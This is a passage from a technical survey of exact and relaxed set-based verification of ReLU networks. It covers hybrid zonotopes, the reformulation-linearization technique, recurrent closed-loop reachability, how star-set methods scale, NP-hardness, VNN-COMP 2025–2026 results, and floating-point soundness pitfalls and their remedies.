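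To restore it, Glunt and colleagues use the reformulation-linearization technique, an older method from integer programming. They first rewrite the binary coefficients to take the values 0 and 1, then multiply the constraints by products of the binary coefficients s and the terms 1 − s. Since s is 0 or 1, they can replace s² with s, and they replace every other product with a new variable. The level d of the method is the number of binary coefficients multiplied together. Level 1 gives the weakest tightening, and using all the binary coefficients gives the convex hull.

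The exact hull is much larger than the original set. For a hybrid zonotope with g continuous generators, k binary generators and q equations, the hull has 2ᵏ(3g + 1) − k − 1 continuous generators and 2ᵏ(2g + q) equations. The small network's set has ten continuous generators and six equations, and its hull has 121 and 104, respectively. For the 40-neuron network of Ortiz and colleagues, the hull would have more than 500 trillion generators.

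Glunt and colleagues applied the technique to a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, which had learned a bumpy function on a square. They wanted the convex hull of the inputs where the output is at least 0.5, since a planner could treat that hull as one obstacle.

| Description of the set | Continuous generators | Binary generators | Equations | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct construction | 83 | 20 | 71 | not reported |
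| After removing redundant parts | 21 | 5 | 14 | the whole square |
| Level 1 | 1,118 | 5 | 504 | 3.2% larger in area than the hull |
| Level 5 | 2,042 | 5 | 1,792 | the convex hull |

Level 1 gives most of the benefit with about half the generators and less than a third of the equations. But the starting description had only five binary coefficients left, and each additional one roughly doubles the size of the sharp version. Glunt and colleagues cite earlier studies in which sharp descriptions reduced the number of branches a solver explores, but they didn't time a solver on their own sets. It is therefore unclear whether exploring fewer branches would save enough time to make up for solving linear programs with about a hundred times as many variables.

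### Recurrent networks with a limit on binary coefficients

Using binary coefficients for only some of the neurons also shortens the search. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* does this for recurrent networks, in which each neuron's value also depends on the layer's output at the previous time step. One network models a machine and another controls it, so the output at one step is the input at the next.

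The method builds a hybrid zonotope of pairs, each containing a starting state and the state reached from it after t steps. Only unstable neurons need binary coefficients. With Nₜ unstable neurons up to step t, the hybrid zonotope needs 4Nₜ continuous generators, Nₜ binary generators and 3Nₜ equations, plus those of the starting set. The method estimates each neuron's range with CROWN's linear bounds, because computing the exact range would take two MILPs per neuron. As with exact star sets, the result stays exact even if these ranges are loose, but loose ranges can make stable neurons look unstable, which here adds unnecessary binary coefficients.

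The user sets a limit on the number of binary coefficients. The method ranks the unstable neurons across all layers and time steps by the area of their triangles. It describes the neurons with the largest triangles exactly and relaxes the others, giving each relaxed neuron five continuous generators and no binary one. Raising the limit never makes the set larger, and the set is exact once the limit reaches the number of unstable neurons.

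In the small network, z1 and z2 both have triangles of area 2. A limit of one binary coefficient gives a bound of 3 on y, the same as splitting one neuron, and a limit of two gives a bound of 2, the same as splitting both. Suppose we add a neuron z3 = 2.5 − r1 − r2, whose range in interval arithmetic is [−1.5, 2.5] and whose triangle has area 1.875. With a limit of two, the method relaxes z3 and gives r1 + r2 + r3 the range [2.5, 3.25], although the true sum is always 2.5. A tighter range for z3 would have shown that it is always on and needs no third binary coefficient.

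The main test is a system of two carts connected by springs and dampers, with one network of four neurons for the carts and another of eight for the controller. Steps 2 to 5 have 3, 5, 6 and 9 unstable neurons. Nine binary coefficients give the exact sets for all the steps. With a limit of two, the sets are larger but still contain the exact ones. The paper shows this in plots but doesn't report running times or the sets' areas, so the test doesn't show how much time the limit saves.

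Intersecting the same pairs with an unsafe region at step 5 also gives all the starting states that reach it, and running the networks forward from those states produces the unsafe paths. In the test, the intersection found the starting states from which the carts enter a small unsafe region at that step.

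## How far exact star computation scales and how its answers can fail

The exact algorithm's running time is roughly the number of star sets multiplied by the time to solve each one's linear programs. The number of star sets depends on how many neurons are unstable on the given input set. Exact analysis can become intractable for large networks because of the number of unstable activations, according to Tumlin and colleagues. The size of each linear program depends on how many inputs can vary. Network size matters less directly, because it mainly sets the size of the matrices.

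### Unstable neurons, inputs and the width of the set

The small network shows the effect of the width alone. Suppose each input can differ by up to w from its value at the point (0.8, 0.1), where z1 = 0.9 and z2 = 0.7. Then z1 and z2 can each differ from these values by up to 2w.

| w | Unstable neurons | Nonempty star sets |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.35 | none | 1 |
| between 0.35 and 0.45 | z2 | 2 |
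| between 0.45 and 0.8 | z1 and z2 | 3 |
| above 0.8 | z1 and z2 | 4 |

Running time also depends on the weights, even when the architecture doesn't change. In the 2026 verification competition, the first 45 ACAS Xu cases appear to be property φ1 on each of the 45 networks, all with 300 ReLUs and the same input box. The star-based tool nnenum took between 1.0 and 77.5 seconds per case.

Any other quantity that can vary also adds predicate variables. NNV can now verify networks whose weights are uncertain, for example because they were rounded to fewer bits. Tumlin and colleagues report that perturbing wide layers, or several layers, greatly increases the dimension of the star sets and makes the linear programs slower to solve.

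### Why most activation patterns never occur

When there are few inputs, geometry rules out most of the 2ᴺ conceivable activation patterns. The limit on the number of regions that 240 lines can cut from a square, used in the previous section, extends to any number of inputs. With m inputs, the n neurons of the first layer cut the input space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. For the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, with 50 neurons and five inputs, that is 2,369,936 regions, compared with 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) patterns.

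Later layers can cut these regions further. In 2019, Hanin and Rolnick bounded the average number of patterns for networks with random weights, in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. For N neurons and m inputs, with N at least m, a cube that isn't too small contains on average at most

(TN)ᵐ / m!

patterns per unit of volume. The constant T depends on how steep the network's function is and how spread out its biases are. The number of layers doesn't appear in the formula. With T = 1, a network with 300 neurons and five inputs gets a bound of about 20 billion, compared with 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns. Halving every side of the cube divides the bound by 32.

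Hanin and Rolnick also counted patterns in trained networks, including ones trained to memorize their data, and found that the counts still grew at close to this rate. Their theorem is about averages, though, so it doesn't bound the count for any particular network.

The formula also stops helping when there are many inputs. With 784 inputs, 1,000 neurons and T = 1, it gives about 10⁴²¹, more than the 10³⁰¹ patterns that exist. For image classifiers, the count stays manageable only if the set of images is small enough that few neurons are unstable.

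### Why the worst case remains

Some networks do reach the limit, even with a single input. Take an input x in [0, 1] and a layer that computes

2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½).

This function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it maps each half of the interval onto all of [0, 1]. If every layer computes this function, one neuron per layer is unstable on every star set, and the number of star sets doubles with each layer. Twenty such layers have 40 neurons and produce 1,048,576 star sets. The final function has a slope of about a million in places, so T is very large and Hanin and Rolnick's theorem still holds.

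No cleverer algorithm is likely to remove the worst case. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in their paper on Reluplex that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. A similar construction works as follows, for a formula made of clauses such as "p or not q or r", with one input in [0, 1] for each logical variable:

- Each clause gets one neuron, here max(0, x_q − x_p − x_r). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, it outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
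- The first output, y1, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- The second output, y2, adds up max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − ½) over all the inputs. It is 0 if every input is 0 or 1, and positive otherwise.

The network can reach the region y1 ≥ 1, y2 ≤ 0 exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. A program that could verify every such network in polynomial time could therefore solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. A violation has a short proof, which is an input or an activation pattern that leads to it. No known type of safety proof is equally short for every safe network.

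### Star-based tools in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verification tools on the same problems and machines that cost the same to rent. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. The organizers scale the points so that every benchmark counts equally.

Three of the entrants rely mainly on star sets: nnenum, NNV, and n2v, a Python successor to NNV that first entered in 2026. StarV did not enter in 2025 or 2026. The table compares the three with α,β-CROWN, which won both years. α,β-CROWN propagates linear bounds through the network on a graphics card and splits neurons or inputs where the bounds are too loose. The figures are for the regular track, which had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026.

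| Year | Tool | Place | Benchmarks entered | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | 1 of 7 | 16 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| 2025 | NNV | 5 of 7 | 15 | 747 | 354 | 0 |
| 2025 | nnenum | 6 of 7 | 11 | 810 | 786 | 0 |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | 1 of 13 | 24 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2026 | NNV | 5 of 13 | 19 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 2026 | n2v | 8 of 13 | 21 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
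| 2026 | nnenum | 11 of 13 | 13 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

Results for individual benchmarks show more about what makes a case hard. The next table gives the number of properties that nnenum and α,β-CROWN proved in 2025, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025).

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Proved by nnenum | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
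|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 150,528 | 138 million | 14 | 17 |
| Collins RUL (wear of aircraft parts) | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 39 | 39 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 139 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 30 | 4,000 | 340 | 433 |
| TLL Verify Bench (synthetic) | 2 | 17,000–67 million | 1 | 15 |
| SAT ReLU (logical formulas) | 2–100 | 100–35,000 | 9 | 50 |
| Relusplitter | 5–3,000 | 13,000–625,000 | 22 | 151 |

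The largest network was among the easier ones for nnenum, because many of its properties let only a few pixels vary. SAT ReLU builds its networks from logical formulas, much as in the construction above, and nnenum proved only 9 of the 50 safe cases. The TLL Verify Bench networks have only two inputs, but their input set is the whole square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], and some of the networks are very large.

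Relusplitter comes closest to testing the effect of unstable neurons directly. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, if a neuron's value z is always positive, we can choose any number τ inside its range and write

z = max(0, z − τ) − max(0, τ − z) + τ,

which replaces one stable neuron with two unstable ones. In the small network, z3 = 2.5 − r1 − r2 is always on. Rewriting it with τ = 1.5 raises the number of star sets from four to seven, although no output changes. The benchmark also includes some of the original networks, and these come from several sources, so nnenum's low count isn't due to the rewriting alone.

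The competition reports don't break the results down by mode, so it is unclear how often the exact method settled a case. NNV first searches for counterexamples. If it finds none, it tries relaxed and approximate star sets, and it uses the exact method only if those fail. The exact method therefore produced at most all 1,028 of NNV's proofs in 2026, and probably far fewer. On SAT ReLU that year, NNV found all 50 violations but proved none of the 50 safe cases.

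Some of NNV's "proofs" may also come from conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. On the CIFAR-100 image classifiers in 2025, NNV reported 190 of the 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 properties were reported as both proved and violated. When the organizers accepted counterexamples that missed the unsafe region by up to 10⁻⁶, NNV got 19 penalties on this benchmark and fell behind nnenum. Conformal prediction probably produced many of NNV's answers, since no other tool proved more than 100 of these properties.

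Results also depend heavily on the software. The representation was the same in 2025 and 2026, but the share of regular-track cases that nnenum solved fell from 59% to 41%, while NNV's share rose from 41% to 59%. The benchmarks changed too, but nnenum also did worse on those that both years shared. It solved 15 of the 18 VGGNet16 cases in 2025 and none in 2026, although its developers had changed it to use less memory on convolutional layers.

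Hardware also matters. nnenum ran only on CPUs, and NNV used the GPU only for conformal prediction. The organizers of both competitions note that the best tools compute linear bounds on GPUs and combine them with branch and bound. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, combines star sets with other techniques, including a branch-and-bound solver of this kind. The rankings are therefore good evidence that current star-based tools are behind, but weaker evidence about how much of the gap comes from the star sets themselves.

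### How an exact method can give a wrong answer

The proof that the exact algorithm is correct assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In double precision, each operation has a relative error of up to about 10⁻¹⁶, so a sum of 50 products is off by at most about 10⁻¹⁴ times the size of its terms, compared with about 3 × 10⁻⁶ in single precision. Rounding slightly shifts the center and basis vectors of each star set, and later layers with large weights can magnify the errors.

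LP solvers introduce larger errors. A typical solver accepts a point that violates a constraint by up to about 10⁻⁶ and may stop slightly short of the true maximum. The direction of such an error determines whether it threatens a proof.

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Range too wide | unnecessary splits in the exact method |
| Empty star set kept | lost time, or a false alarm |
| Range too narrow | real outputs may be lost, so a "safe" answer may be false |
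| Nonempty star set discarded | real outputs may be lost, so a "safe" answer may be false |
| Counterexample slightly outside the input set | a "violated" answer may be false |

Losing a thin star set can be harmless in a ReLU network. Because the network is continuous, if every input in the lost set is within a distance t of an input in a star set that the program kept, every lost output is within t times the network's steepest slope of an output that remains. The unit step activation is discontinuous, so a thin star set can have completely different outputs from its neighbors.

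It also gives little protection if the network is very steep. Consider a network with one input x in [−1, 1] and the output

y = 10⁷·max(0, x) − 2·10⁷·max(0, x − 10⁻⁷) + 10⁷·max(0, x − 2·10⁻⁷).

The output y is 0 almost everywhere but rises to 1 at x = 10⁻⁷. Suppose a program treats any bound within 10⁻⁶ of zero as zero. After splitting at the first neuron, it computes that on the half where x ≥ 0, the second neuron's minimum is −10⁻⁷ and the third's is −2·10⁻⁷, so it treats both as on. The three terms then cancel, and the program wrongly concludes that y is always 0. Random testing would probably not catch the mistake, because only one input in 20 million gives an output above 0.5. Weights of 10⁷ are unusual, but ordinary weights can multiply to a slope that large over many layers.

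Kaulen and colleagues also found that some competition counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded differently. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes stricter rules. A counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organizers compute its output with fixed software. If the output misses the unsafe region by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the counterexample can't refute another tool's proof.

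The organizers don't explain nnenum's 58 wrong answers in 2026, 54 of them on safeNLP. The penalties also cover invalid or missing counterexamples, so these answers may not be false proofs. nnenum had no penalties on safeNLP the year before, and NeuralSAT, which doesn't use star sets, had 86 there in 2026. The stricter check on inputs may be part of the cause. Without the penalties, nnenum would have scored about 617 instead of 489 and still placed 11th.

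A tool with no penalties may still be unsound, because the organizers usually learn that a proof is false only when another tool finds a counterexample. SAT ReLU is an exception, since its designer knows every correct answer in advance. nnenum made no mistakes there in either year, but it proved only 12 properties in total.

### Checks and remedies

A program can check a counterexample by moving its input back inside the permitted set and running the network on it again. To avoid misjudging a neuron's sign, it can treat every neuron whose range comes within a small tolerance of zero as unstable. This adds splits but loses no outputs.

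Emptiness and range checks can avoid relying on the solver's accuracy altogether by using the kind of bound that PyRAT computes for constrained zonotopes. The LP solver usually supplies the multipliers, one nonnegative number for each inequality of the predicate Cα ≤ d. If every coefficient lies in [−1, 1], then for any vector λ of such multipliers

w·α ≤ λ·d + Σⱼ |wⱼ − (λC)ⱼ|.

As with PyRAT's bound, an inaccurate λ can make the result looser but not wrong, so a program only has to compute the right-hand side and round it up. On star set A, where y = 2α1, the best multiplier for the inequality α1 ≤ 1 is 2. If the solver returns 1.999, the bound is 1.999 + 0.001, which is still 2.

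The same idea can prove that a star set is empty. The unnecessary off copy of star set B had the inequalities −α1 − α2 ≤ 0 and α1 + α2 ≤ −0.5. Multiplying them by the slightly wrong multipliers 1 and 0.999 and adding the results gives −0.001(α1 + α2) ≤ −0.4995. The left side is never below −0.002 on the box, so no point in the box satisfies both inequalities.

This handles solver errors but not the rounding in c and V, which needs interval arithmetic or a margin. PyRAT, for example, already offers safe rounding on CPUs. The competition organizers hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. For the exact star method, such a proof could consist of the tree of splits and a vector of multipliers for each final star set, so it would grow with the number of star sets.

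Safe rounding can prevent a program from proving a property that holds with no margin. The small network's largest output is exactly 2, so a program that rounds every bound upward may not be able to prove y ≤ 2, although it can easily prove y ≤ 2.5.
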